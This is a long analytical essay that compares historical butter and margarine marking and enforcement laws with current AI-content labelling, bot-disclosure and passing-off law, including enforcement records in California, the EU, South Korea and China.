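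In *Botercontrole in Nederland*, a doctoral thesis comparing inspection systems, Knapp generally preferred this combination of private stations and state supervision. It is less clear how much trade the Dutch mark won back. The margarine manufacturers' association supported the aim of a 1907 bill against exports of adulterated butter, though Dutch delegates were still resisting a tracer in margarine that year. Inspecting butter placed little burden on margarine manufacturers, whereas a tracer would have changed their product.

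### Why honest sellers want a mark

In Minneapolis in 1916, butter cost 40 cents a pound and margarine 26. If shoppers valued the two at those prices and believed that a quarter of the "butter" on sale was really margarine, they should be willing to pay 36.5 cents a pound for it on average. An honest dairy would then lose 3.5 cents a pound to other sellers' fraud, so it would be willing to pay a cent a pound for a mark that shoppers trusted.

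The mark is worth that only if cheats can't easily get it. Honest dairies therefore had a reason to want strict inspection, even though it was a nuisance, because one bad cask could damage every creamery that used the same horn mark. A manufacturer forced to put sesame oil in his margarine gained nothing from a stricter test. This difference in motive is the main advantage of a mark of origin over a tracer, and it should apply to photographs as well as butter.

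### Camera credentials

Content Credentials can act as a mark of origin for photographs. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. It stores the signature in the file with details such as the device and time. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature against a public key. If a person alters the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so a photographer can crop or brighten a picture and keep a record of the edit.

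A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, or of a screen showing an AI-made picture, so the signature doesn't establish that the scene was real. The Lur mark had a similar limit. It guaranteed that butter came from an approved creamery, but it couldn't guarantee what a British grocer did after opening the cask. Danish inspectors, however, could visit the creamery and taste the butter. Nobody inspects a photographer's work this way, so the credential depends on how well the camera's manufacturer has protected the key.

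Credentials are also metadata, which platforms often strip or fail to read. IPTC recommends that AI generators record the use of AI in both ordinary photo metadata and Content Credentials, so that a platform is more likely to detect one of them. A photographer has more reason than a forger to attach credentials, and can keep the signed original in case somebody questions a copy.

### "Human-made" certificates

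In a "human-made" certificate, a maker or certifying body states that a person created a work with little or no help from AI. This suits novels and illustrations better than a camera credential does, because no device records their whole creation. The certifier must first decide how much AI help to allow, and writers may reasonably disagree about the limit if one used AI to correct spelling and another used it to suggest a plot.

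Checking the claim is harder. Butter inspectors could test for butyric acid and watch people make the product, but a finished novel contains nothing comparable to test for. A certifier can ask for drafts, notes or a signed declaration. Drafts are persuasive when they show months of changes, though AI can write drafts too, and how far a declaration can be trusted depends on the penalty for a false one. Interviews or recorded working sessions would be better evidence, but few authors would want to pay for them or put up with them.

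A cheap certificate based on the author's word might therefore attract dishonest sellers as readily as honest ones. It could still be useful if it created a clear promise that buyers could enforce, as a trade mark licence does. A body that checked a random sample of works and publicly withdrew certificates would come closer to the Danish system. It would probably have to charge for this, which would suit established publishers better than an unknown writer who sells stories for a few dollars.

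### Honest people without a mark

When some honest sellers adopt a mark, the rest become harder to distinguish from cheats. In the earlier example of 100,000 images, if 60,000 of the 70,000 real ones carried trustworthy camera credentials and none of the AI-made ones did, removing the images with credentials and those the detector flagged would leave about 10,000 real images and 15,000 AI-made ones. An image with neither mark would then have about a 60% chance of being AI-made, up from 18% before the credentials were introduced.

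The viewer has reasoned correctly, and the people who took those 10,000 photographs have done nothing wrong. Some own old phones, and will for years after California's rule for new devices starts in 2028. Others sent their pictures through an app that removed the credentials. A witness to police violence may have removed the credentials deliberately, because data about the device and the time could help somebody identify the photographer.

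Denmark accepted a similar drawback with its Lur mark for butter. A farmer who made good butter from unpasteurised cream could not use the mark and so could not export the butter, however honestly he described it. He lost income as a result. If newspapers, courts or platforms began to reject photographs without credentials, they might also lose the only evidence of an event.

Fewer people would be in this position if ordinary phones offered free credentials, or if there were a way to prove that a picture came from a genuine camera without revealing whose. Neither would help with photographs that already exist, which editors and judges will still need to authenticate by questioning the photographer, examining the original file and comparing other pictures of the same event.

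## Could the authorities catch and punish violators?

Officials can enforce a marking law only if they know who makes the product, can test whether a sample breaks the rule, have enough inspectors to use the test, and can impose a penalty that outweighs what a violator gains. American margarine law partly met each of these conditions, yet the Treasury announced in 1915 that it had missed an enormous amount of fraud. AI disclosure laws are much newer, and there is almost no record of anyone enforcing them outside China.

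### Licences, stamps and two scientists

The federal act of 1886 required annual licences, which gave officials a list of manufacturers and dealers. Manufacturers paid the tax by buying stamps and fixing them to each package, so an unstamped tub was evidence of an offence. The act also put one analytical chemist and one microscopist in the tax commissioner's office, each paid $2,500 a year. According to *Internal revenue laws in force April 1, 1927* (1927), the commissioner could hire more if Congress provided the money. The commissioner also decided which disputed products were taxable. These decisions were final under the act, but courts later reviewed some of them.

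Two scientists could test only a small part of a national trade. Zócalo Public Square, citing a 1900 report by Michigan's dairymen, says the act failed because inspection took more time and money than state inspectors had. The dairymen wanted a tougher law, so they had reason to call this one weak, but their complaint is plausible. To catch a grocer, an inspector had to buy a pound of "butter" without being recognised, have it analysed and persuade a court. The Treasury also had little financial reason to help. All margarine was taxed at the same two cents, so the government lost no revenue when a grocer sold it as butter from a properly stamped tub.

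The 1902 act gave the Treasury a reason to care about margarine's colour, but it also gave manufacturers a new reason to lie about it. A manufacturer who declared coloured margarine as uncoloured now saved 9.75 cents in tax on every pound, whereas the same lie would have saved nothing before 1902.

### What the Treasury found in 1915

In 1915, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo announced the preliminary results of an investigation into these frauds. *Producers of Oleomargarine Have Been Persistent Violators of the Law*, a newspaper report of the announcement, put the government's loss since 1902 at at least $27 million in "stamp and special taxes". Manufacturers had fraudulently sold more than 200 million pounds of coloured margarine in that time.

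*The Margarine Trade* (1915), in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, gave a fuller account. Margarine manufacturers had sold about 150 million pounds of the total as uncoloured to dealers, who in many cases sold it to customers as butter. Butter manufacturers had made the remaining 50 million pounds or so and sold it as butter without paying any tax.

At 9.75 cents a pound, $27 million would be the tax on about 277 million pounds of margarine. That is the most the sum could represent, because it included "special taxes", which were annual licence fees that did not depend on sales, and because the butter manufacturers had evaded the full ten cents a pound. The Treasury's quantities imply about $14.6 million in tax on the 150 million pounds and $5 million on the other 50 million, or $19.6 million in all. Unpaid licence fees presumably account for much of the remaining $7.4 million, though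 some of it may be tax on margarine beyond the round figure of 200 million pounds.

The Treasury's estimate of 200 million pounds of untaxed coloured margarine over thirteen years comes to about 15 million pounds a year. Manufacturers paid the ten-cent rate on only 6.4 million pounds in 1914, so the untaxed trade was probably more than twice the size of the taxed one. The Treasury was publicising its own crackdown and may have preferred a large estimate, but even half that amount of untaxed margarine would have exceeded the taxed amount.

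About three-quarters of the fraud began with margarine manufacturers, which the government was supposed to license and inspect. Having a list of manufacturers evidently did not help much while officials failed to look closely at what the firms produced.

When the revenue bureau did investigate, violators could face severe punishment. Since January 1915, courts had convicted 42 violators and sent 29 of them to prison for between one month and three and a half years. The government also seized factories and sold at least one. But St. Louis alone had 34 convictions and 27 prison sentences, apparently included in these totals, so manufacturers elsewhere may still have faced little risk.

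The bureau had recovered $851,000 in unpaid taxes, and courts had imposed $148,000 in fines. Together these were less than 4% of the estimated loss, though the Treasury expected to collect much more. Stricter enforcement also raised ordinary tax receipts. The two most recent fiscal years had brought in over 21% of all the margarine tax collected since 1902, compared with about 15% if receipts had been equal in each of the thirteen years.

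The government had been far more forgiving in March 1913. Several large manufacturers had used cottonseed oil treated with sulphur, which made their margarine look like butter, and a House committee calculated that they owed $1.2 million in tax. The committee recommended against a settlement, but Treasury Secretary Franklin MacVeagh settled the penalties in one of his last acts in office, apparently for $101,000.

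The settlement came to about eight cents for every dollar of unpaid tax. *Inquiry Is Ordered*, a newspaper report from Chicago, describes how Judge Landis then told a special grand jury to investigate. He accepted that the settlement might have ended the companies' criminal liability for the fraud itself. But he told the jurors the companies' officers and lawyers could still face conspiracy charges, as could any public official who had knowingly taken part.

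### Registration in Britain

Britain had no margarine tax, so it relied on local food inspectors instead of revenue agents. The Margarine Act of 1887 required every margarine factory to register with its local authority. Inspectors could take samples of any unmarked butter or butter substitute on display without buying it. The law presumed that unmarked margarine was on sale as butter, so an inspector did not have to prove what the grocer had told his customers. The maximum fine was £20 (a little under $100 at the time) for a first offence, £50 for a second and £100 for any later one.

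The Butter and Margarine Act of 1907 extended registration to factories that blended or reworked butter, where a dishonest owner could easily mix in another fat. It also let officers enter registered premises, watch the work and take samples.

This system was cheaper for honest manufacturers, who did not need a $600 licence. Dishonest ones had less to gain, since there was no tax to avoid by lying about colour. But a grocer could still profit by selling margarine at the price of butter, and the chance of catching him depended on how many samples his local authority was willing to pay for.

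### When does cheating stop paying?

A seller who cares only about money will obey the law if

*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the law*

The chance of a penalty depends both on whether anyone discovers the violation and on whether officials then act.

A Minneapolis grocer who dyed white margarine himself in 1916 and sold 100 pounds of it a week as butter would have gained 14 cents a pound, or $728 a year. Courts in Harrisburg, Manchester and Boston had fined margarine sellers $100, which would not have deterred him even if he were certain to pay it once a year. A $1,000 fine would have deterred him only if he had more than a 73% chance of paying it each year. Even that fine would have cost him little if his supplier had guaranteed him against prosecution, as the Senate committee believed some large manufacturers did.

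To compare the penalties, suppose that an AI provider saves $500,000 a year by leaving the required marks out of its pictures. The Californian penalty in the table assumes one violation a day for a year, and the EU and South Korean penalties are the maximum fines.

| Violator | Yearly gain | Penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer, usual state fine | $728 | $100 | Even certainty is not enough |
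| Grocer, larger fine | $728 | $1,000 | 73% |
| AI provider, California | $500,000 | $1.8 million | 27% |
| AI provider, EU | €500,000 | €15 million | 3% |
| AI provider, South Korea | $500,000 | About $20,000 | Even certainty is not enough |

South Korea's maximum fine would matter as little to this provider as the $100 fine did to the grocer. The EU's maximum could deter the provider even if enforcement were rare, but regulators may impose much smaller fines. Courts can be lenient too. FDA's *Sale of colored oleomargarine* records that a later seller, Herman Lerich, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a $1,000 fine and a year in jail, but the court suspended both and put him on probation for five years.

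A provider's gain from violating the law might also be much larger than the cost of compliance. If a provider gained $20 million of business by leaving out marks that users disliked, California's penalty would not deter it, even if it was certain to pay. But a large company has a reputation to protect and often wants government contracts, so the formula probably understates its reasons to comply.

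### Thirteen companies and their detectors

A margarine inspector needed a chemist to test a sample, but an AI inspector can generate a picture with a company's tool and run it through the company's own detector in a few minutes. Indicator did this in August 2026 with WITNESS, a digital rights group. They examined thirteen companies whose services appeared to exceed a million monthly users, which was then California's threshold. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno.

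Seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a tool that correctly identified all the test images made by its own company's generator. The other five could therefore have given a user a wrong answer about an image from their own company's generator, which is the easiest kind for them to recognise.

Indicator called the missing detectors an apparent breach of current law. This was reasonable for California, where the duty already applied, but less clear for the EU. Only signatories of the EU's voluntary code had promised to provide a detector, and systems already on the market had until December to mark their output. The audit also took place within weeks of the laws taking effect, so some companies may have been late without intending to ignore the rules.

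Morrison Foerster notes that California's act, as amended on 30 September, lets providers place reasonable limits on access to their detection tools to prevent malicious use. This is sensible, because a forger could keep altering a picture and retesting it until the detector no longer recognised it. But a company could also use such limits to make ordinary checks inconvenient.

The amendment removed the user threshold, which also made it harder to know who must comply. Indicator could use estimates of web traffic to identify companies likely to be covered, and a regulator can easily name the dozen largest providers. But the act does not require providers to register, so a regulator may not know that a small one exists until somebody complains.

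### Enforcement in California

As of early December 2026, no public case under the California AI Transparency Act seems to have followed the audit. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can bring such a case. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

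Bonta's office is clearly willing to take on a large AI company. In September 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. The state sued OpenAI in November, but the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes a case about inadequate safeguards and monitoring of advanced models rather than labels. An office with limited staff may reasonably consider a security breach more urgent than a missing detector, which makes a penalty for the latter less likely.

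More states may become enforcers. Washington plans similar requirements from January 2027, and Gonzalez, writing for Compliance Week, expects Oregon and New York to follow.

California's older bot law, SB 1001, has been in force for more than seven years without any widely reported case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You?* (2018) predicted before the law took effect that its intent requirement would make violations harder to prove. The law also does not specify who enforces it. The law firm expected officials to use California's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the bot law, proposed naming the officials who could sue.

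Bots are also hard to detect. AdExchanger's *California’s Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* notes that investigators of the 2016 election struggled to distinguish automated accounts from anonymous human ones. Many observers regarded SB 1001 more as a statement of policy than as a basis for active enforcement, and so far they appear to have been right. The law may still have persuaded some honest businesses to identify their bots, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

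### The EU's missing supervisors

No fine under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has been widely reported either, though the article had applied for only four months by early December. Much of its enforcement depends on national authorities, and many countries were slow to set them up. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on the delay. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact for market supervision by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so.

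Denmark, whose inspectors once controlled every export butter wrapper, had not appointed a national supervisor when the AI labelling duties took effect. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Danes therefore had no domestic channel for complaints. A Danish advertiser who left the label off a deepfake that month could in theory receive a large fine, but there was almost no chance of this happening.

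The Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers in August, but its resources are modest too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Those staff assess general-purpose models, so the figure is little guide to how many people will check labels. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

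### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea has deliberately reduced the chance of a penalty to almost nothing for now. *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (문, 2026) reported that the grace period of at least a year covers investigations as well as fines.

Companies needed some of that time to work out what the law required. By late September, the science ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duty. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) describes one source of confusion. The ministry's guidelines let a business choose between a visible mark and a hidden one, but if it chooses the hidden mark, it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Some companies saw little point in a hidden mark if they still had to notify users.

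People also disagreed about who should apply the mark. A lawyer quoted in the article argued that the duty should fall on a model's developer, who can build a watermark into it, and not on a business that only uses the model. A bill before the National Assembly would divide the duty between them. A grace period is easier to justify while such questions are unsettled, but a company that ignores the law during that year gains an advantage over one that complies.

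### China's penalties

China has by far the longest enforcement record. By late November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had summoned the operators of several apps over missing labels. According to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025), the regulator gave operators deadlines to fix the problem and had some apps shut down or removed from app stores.

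In February 2026, the regulator turned to users, reporting penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). Some of the accounts had impersonated public figures or invented incidents. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action the authorities had disclosed since labels became compulsory.

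In April the regulator penalised three services owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI. The measures included interviews with the company, formal warnings and orders to correct the labelling failures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the penalties exceeded what ByteDance had saved by leaving labels out.

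Larger totals from China need more caution. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts in the second phase of a campaign that also targeted violent content, impersonation and harm to children. In the first phase, which began in April, authorities removed over 6 million items and dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Neither report separates missing labels from other offences. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) has a similar problem because its summary mentions "other content" as well as AI-made videos.

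China has shown that a government can enforce labels on a large scale if it supervises platforms closely and can order them to search their users' posts. Chinese platforms must also verify users' identities, so a penalised user can't disappear as easily as one elsewhere. But the same regulator censors political speech, and it may sometimes use a missing label as a pretext for removing a post. Its figures also cover only the violations it punished, whereas the American Treasury in 1915 also estimated how much fraud it had missed.

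### Companies with offices and users without names

A large AI provider is easier to inspect than a margarine factory was. Its product is available to anyone, so an official can test it without a warrant, and the company has an office, bank accounts and lawyers who can receive a complaint. If such a provider leaves out the required marks for long, the most likely explanation is that officials have chosen not to act or have too few staff.

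An anonymous user is much harder to catch. An official first has to establish that a picture is AI-made, even though the user may have removed the mark or used a model that never added one, and then has to find the user. Suppose a scammer expects to make $10,000 from a fake video and has a 1% chance of being identified and punished. The penalty would have to exceed $1 million to deter the scammer, who probably couldn't pay it.

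Many of the laws avoid this problem by exempting private users. South Korea's labelling duty applies to developers and to businesses that offer AI services, and the EU's visible label applies only to people who use AI professionally. These limits make the laws easier to enforce and spare people who make harmless pictures for friends, but they exempt some people who intend to deceive.

Officials can still reach some anonymous users indirectly, through the companies those users depend on. The revenue bureau used a similar approach in 1915 when it seized factories, since closing one factory stopped the supply to many dishonest grocers. Someone who makes deepfakes may need a generator, a website to download it from and a platform with an audience. California's coming rule for websites that host generators may help, but people who have already downloaded a generator will still have a working copy.

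## Can the law stop false identity without requiring a label?

The law of passing off forbids a seller from posing as another company but usually leaves the seller to decide how to avoid the deception, whereas a marking law specifies the mark. Passing off relies on lawsuits by companies that lose sales to an impostor, which have a reason to sue even when officials are too busy to investigate. American courts apply much the same rule under the name of unfair competition. Judges developed the rule without first having to define a product category such as margarine or AI.

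### Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage

In 1990, Lord Oliver, a judge in the House of Lords (then Britain's highest court), set out the three elements of passing off, which Teoh's *Morons in a Hurry, Buying Lemons in a Jiffy* explains. The claimant must have goodwill, meaning that the public recognises the claimant's goods by a name, design or package, even if buyers don't know who the claimant is. The defendant must have made a misrepresentation, deliberate or not, that is likely to make people take the defendant's goods for the claimant's. The claimant must also have suffered, or be likely to suffer, damage from that mistake.

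Suppose a scammer copies a bank's website and adds a chatbot that poses as the bank's assistant. The bank could probably prove all three elements. Customers recognise its name and logo, the chatbot misleads them about whose assistant it is, and the bank loses business or trust.

A seller can misrepresent goods using only true words. In the 1890s Frank Reddaway's company in Manchester sold belts for driving machinery as "Camel Hair Belting". George Banham, a former employee, set up his own firm and sold belts under the same name. His belts were made of camel hair, and the Court of Appeal ruled that nobody could own a plain description, as the European Rubber Journal recounts. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1896 because buyers had come to take the phrase to mean Reddaway's belts. According to a case digest, *Reddaway and Co Ltd v Banham and Co Ltd*, Banham's firm had to find another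 way to distinguish its goods.

The same problem can arise with a bot disclosure. The chatbot on the fake bank website could truthfully begin with "I am an AI assistant", and customers might then trust it more, since many real banks use AI assistants. The disclosure would correct any belief that they were talking to a person, but they could still think the chatbot belonged to the real bank, which is the more expensive mistake.

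### The plastic lemon

From 1956, British shops sold Jif lemon juice in small plastic containers shaped and coloured like lemons. Reckitt & Colman took over the brand, and competing plastic lemons disappeared from the market. By 1980, an American company, Borden, had won about a quarter of British lemon juice sales with its ReaLemon juice, which it sold in ordinary bottles. In the mid-1980s Borden designed its own plastic lemons, which were somewhat larger than Jif's. The later versions had red or green caps and small labels with Borden's brand.

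Reckitt sued before Borden's lemons reached the public, according to Casemine's summary, *Reckitt and Colman Products Ltd v. Borden Inc & Ors*. During the 22-day trial, Justice Walton considered surveys, witness testimony and experiments in shops. Another summary, *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc*, reports a 1987 ruling in the case that survey results were not admissible as expert evidence, which presumably made the testimony and experiments more important.

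Walton found that shoppers paid little attention to the labels on plastic lemons because they could see without reading them that the lemons contained lemon juice. The labels came off easily, and some shoppers removed them after buying the lemons. Nothing about Borden's three designs would have alerted shoppers to the different brand, and they would probably have assumed that they were buying a new version of Jif.

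Borden argued that a careful shopper who read the label would know at once whose juice it was. The House of Lords rejected this defence in 1990. The judges held that they had to consider the product's actual customers, so it did not matter that more careful or literate people would have avoided the mistake. They also accepted the survey evidence, although the researchers had gathered it in somewhat artificial conditions.

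Shoppers judged yellow margarine by its colour more than by the stamp on the tub, just as Jif's customers relied on shape. An AI persona may have a small caption that says "AI assistant", but also a woman's first name, a photograph and a voice that pauses for breath, all of which suggest a human. The Jif evidence gives some reason to doubt that the caption would outweigh those cues, though it may not apply to AI personas, because lemon juice is a cheap purchase that people make quickly.

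*Jif* also set a lower standard of attention than Article 50's exception for obvious chatbots, which assumes a reasonably well-informed and observant user. The law protected shoppers in *Jif* even though many were not very observant. It doesn't protect everyone, however. Teoh quotes a judge who found that "only a moron in a hurry would be misled" and so dismissed the *Morning Star* newspaper's claim against a rival publisher.

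Lord Bridge agreed with the result in *Jif* reluctantly, since a lemon is an obvious shape for a container of lemon juice. The order still let Borden use a lemon-shaped container if it was unlikely to deceive, or if Borden made clear to the final buyer that the juice was not Jif. But nobody told Borden how large a label or how different a shape would be enough. It could find out only by risking another lawsuit, and the Law Society Gazette described this dispute as a three-year battle. By contrast, an inspector could have quickly checked New Hampshire's half-inch letters with a ruler.

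Passing off can also protect a description that several producers share. Champagne makers have used it against other drinks, and in 1979 the House of Lords extended the principle to advocaat, a liqueur made with eggs. A 2010 judgment about vodka, published by The National Archives, traces this history, including a claim over "champagne perry" that champagne producers lost because they had no evidence of actual confusion after many years of sales. Publishers might bring a similar claim over the words "human-made", but only if readers came to associate the phrase with a fairly definite kind of book.

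### When a customer does the deceiving

Many companies that build AI systems never deal with the people who are misled. They supply a model or a voice to a business, and the business decides what to call it. Drug makers were in a similar position when they sold to pharmacists.

Eli Lilly had sold Coco-Quinine, a liquid medicine of quinine and chocolate, since 1899. The William Warner company sold a cheaper product called Quin-Coco that looked and tasted the same. Warner labelled its bottles clearly, and pharmacists knew what they were buying. But they poured the medicine out of the bottle before selling it, and some gave Quin-Coco to patients who had asked for Coco-Quinine.

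The case reached the US Supreme Court with testimony from more than 200 witnesses. Sutherland (1924), in *William Warner Co v. Eli Lilly & Co*, found that some of Warner's salesmen had told pharmacists they could substitute its product for Lilly's without being detected. More often, the salesmen pointed out that the two products were identical and that the cheaper one would bring a larger profit. He held that the honest labels on Warner's bottles were no defence, because the wrong lay in "designedly enabling the dealers" to deceive their customers. That description would also fit the margarine manufacturers who were said to guarantee their retailers against prosecution.

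A lower court had ordered Warner to stop using chocolate, but Sutherland thought this went too far. The chocolate had no medical effect, but it made the quinine palatable and helped keep it suspended in the liquid, and any manufacturer was free to copy an unpatented recipe. He suggested instead that Warner's labels state that pharmacists must not sell the product as Coco-Quinine or use it to fill orders for Coco-Quinine. The lawsuit therefore ended with a required label after all, though only for one company after it had misbehaved. Patients still wouldn't see the warning, which was meant for pharmacists, who could no longer pretend that Warner approved of substituting its product.

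The Court set limits on this kind of liability in 1982. Ives Laboratories had sold Cyclospasmol, a drug for poor circulation, in blue capsules and in blue and red ones. After its patent expired, other manufacturers sold the same drug in the same colours. They labelled their bulk containers correctly, but when pharmacists transferred the capsules to their own bottles, some typed "Cyclospasmol" on the label.

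Ives sent test shoppers to 83 pharmacists in New York with prescriptions that allowed a substitute. *Inwood Laboratories, Inc., et al. v. Ives Laboratories, Inc* (O'Connor, 1982) reports that 48 supplied the real brand and 35 supplied a generic. Ten of those 35 put the brand name on the label, but nine of the ten told the shopper about the substitution. Only one charged the brand's price. The trial judge concluded that most of the mislabelling came from confusion about New York's rules on substitutes rather than greed.

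O'Connor held that a manufacturer is responsible for a retailer's trade mark infringement if it intentionally induced the infringement, or if it continued to supply a retailer that it knew, or had reason to know, was infringing. It isn't enough that the manufacturer could have anticipated that some pharmacists would cheat. These manufacturers had sent out catalogues that truthfully called their drug "equivalent" or "comparable", and they had no salesmen visiting pharmacists. The colours also had legitimate uses, since patients relied on them to tell their pills apart. The Court overturned the ruling against the manufacturers but sent some of Ives's other claims back for further consideration. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.21 Derivative Liability*, still relies on *Inwood* for its rule on inducement.

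If American courts apply this test to AI, a company that sells a voice generator will not be liable merely because scammers are bound to misuse it. It would be at much greater risk of liability if its salespeople told call centres that callers would never notice they weren't speaking to a well-known bank. It would also be at risk if it left a fraudulent customer's account open after the bank reported that customer. California's AI Transparency Act likewise requires a provider to act only when it knows that a licensee has switched off the marking.

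"Reason to know" could matter more for AI than it did for capsules. A drug maker could not see what a pharmacist typed on a bottle, but a company that runs its model on its own servers may hold a copy of the customer's instructions, including one to pose as a named bank's employee. No company reads every instruction, so courts would have to decide whether an unread record gives the company reason to know. A company that releases an open-weight model usually has no continuing supply to cut off.

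A larger gap in this approach is that the manufacturer can share responsibility only if the retailer has committed a wrong. A business that tells its chatbot to say "I'm Jane, and I'm 20 years old" has not infringed anybody's trade mark, so the AI provider is not liable under *Inwood*.

### Singers and voice actors

People can sometimes sue when somebody imitates them. After Bette Midler refused to sing in a car commercial in the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let Midler's claim go ahead under California law. The court limited the rule to cases where an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

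Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, relied on this rule after Frito-Lay advertised corn chips with an imitation of his gravelly voice. A jury awarded him about $2.4 million for the imitation, mostly in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld that part of the award in 1992. Human singers did the imitations in both cases, so today's AI disclosure laws would not have applied to either advertisement. Even if software had sung the songs, listeners would not have learned from an "AI-generated voice" label that Midler and Waits had refused.

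Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are much less famous. They are voice actors in New York who allege that Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration, copied their voices. The ruling by Oetken (2025), in *Paul Lehrman, et al. v. Lovo, Inc*, sets out their account. An anonymous customer on the freelance website Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for research. Another paid Sage $400 and told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. Both customers turned out to be connected with Lovo.

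The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of a podcast. They discovered that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". They say Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, and that Lovo had played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors. Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two characters had sold very little and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that it removed them.

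In July 2025 Judge Oetken dismissed most of the federal trade mark and copyright claims. He accepted that trade mark law could protect a voice as well as a face, and that the person need not be a celebrity. Earlier claims over a Woody Allen lookalike and altered recordings of a well-known sports broadcaster had succeeded. But a trade mark has to identify where a product comes from. Lehrman's clients paid for his tone, timbre and delivery, so his voice was mostly the product itself, like the juice in the *Jif* case rather than the plastic lemon that held it.

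Oetken let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and with claims under New York's consumer protection law and sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which restrict the commercial use of a person's identity without consent. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) highlights how adaptable those identity provisions proved. The ruling did not establish that Lovo had done anything wrong, because at that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy.

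The case also shows a limit of this kind of protection. The actors insist that Kyle Snow is a direct copy of one man's voice, not a blend of many. If Lovo had mixed a thousand voices until none was recognisable, Lehrman would have had difficulty proving that the result was his, yet podcast listeners could have mistaken it for a human just as easily.

### Fake people who copy nobody

American consumer protection law can cover some uses of invented people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, can act against a business practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the business copied a real trader or celebrity.

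In 2016 the FTC and several states settled a case against Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. According to the FTC's complaint, the site used fake profiles of women to persuade men to pay, because only paying members could send messages. The case did not depend on the profiles imitating particular women. The company paid $1.6 million, or about eight cents for each of the 19 million American customers cited in the complaint. The settlement also covered poor data security, so only part of that payment was for the fake profiles.

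NGL, an app that lets people receive anonymous messages, was popular with teenagers. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that NGL sent users computer-generated messages that appeared to come from people they knew, then sold them a subscription that was supposed to reveal the sender but gave only hints. In 2024, NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to anyone under 18. Here too, the complaint covered other conduct, including the handling of children's data.

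These cases show that a regulator can punish a company for inventing people even when no law requires bots to be disclosed. They were unusually clear cases, because both companies invented people to sell access to them, and the lie obviously affected how customers spent their money. The FTC also acted only after customers had paid for conversations with women who did not exist.

A customer might instead spend twenty minutes discussing a loan with "Emma", an AI that has a human-sounding voice and gives accurate advice. The FTC would have to show that customers cared whether Emma was human. Some would, especially if they had told it about a divorce or an illness, but others would care only about the interest rate.

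### What a bot disclosure adds

A bank that uses a bot called Emma for its own customer service is not passing off, because it presents the service as its own. Passing off concerns whose service a person is using. It does not cover whether a human or a bot is providing that service, which is what a bot disclosure would tell them. This gap is large because most customer-service bots do act for the company they claim to represent.

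Consent creates another gap. Suppose an actress licenses her voice to a companion app, and the app lets lonely users believe that she is talking to them. She can't complain, because she agreed and was paid. The users have been misled, but the right to sue for passing off belongs to the person whose reputation was used. They would need a consumer protection claim, and might struggle to prove a financial loss.

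The table applies these rules to four AI personas. It assumes American law and a disclosure that says only that the persona is an AI.

| AI persona | Who could act without a bot disclosure law? | What would the disclosure correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer's bot that poses as a real bank's assistant | The bank, if it can find the scammer; the authorities, for fraud | Belief that it is human, but not belief that it is the bank's |
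| An unauthorised clone of a famous singer in an advertisement | The singer | Belief that she sang, but perhaps not belief that she approved |
| An invented woman who persuades men to buy a subscription | The FTC or a state | The central lie |
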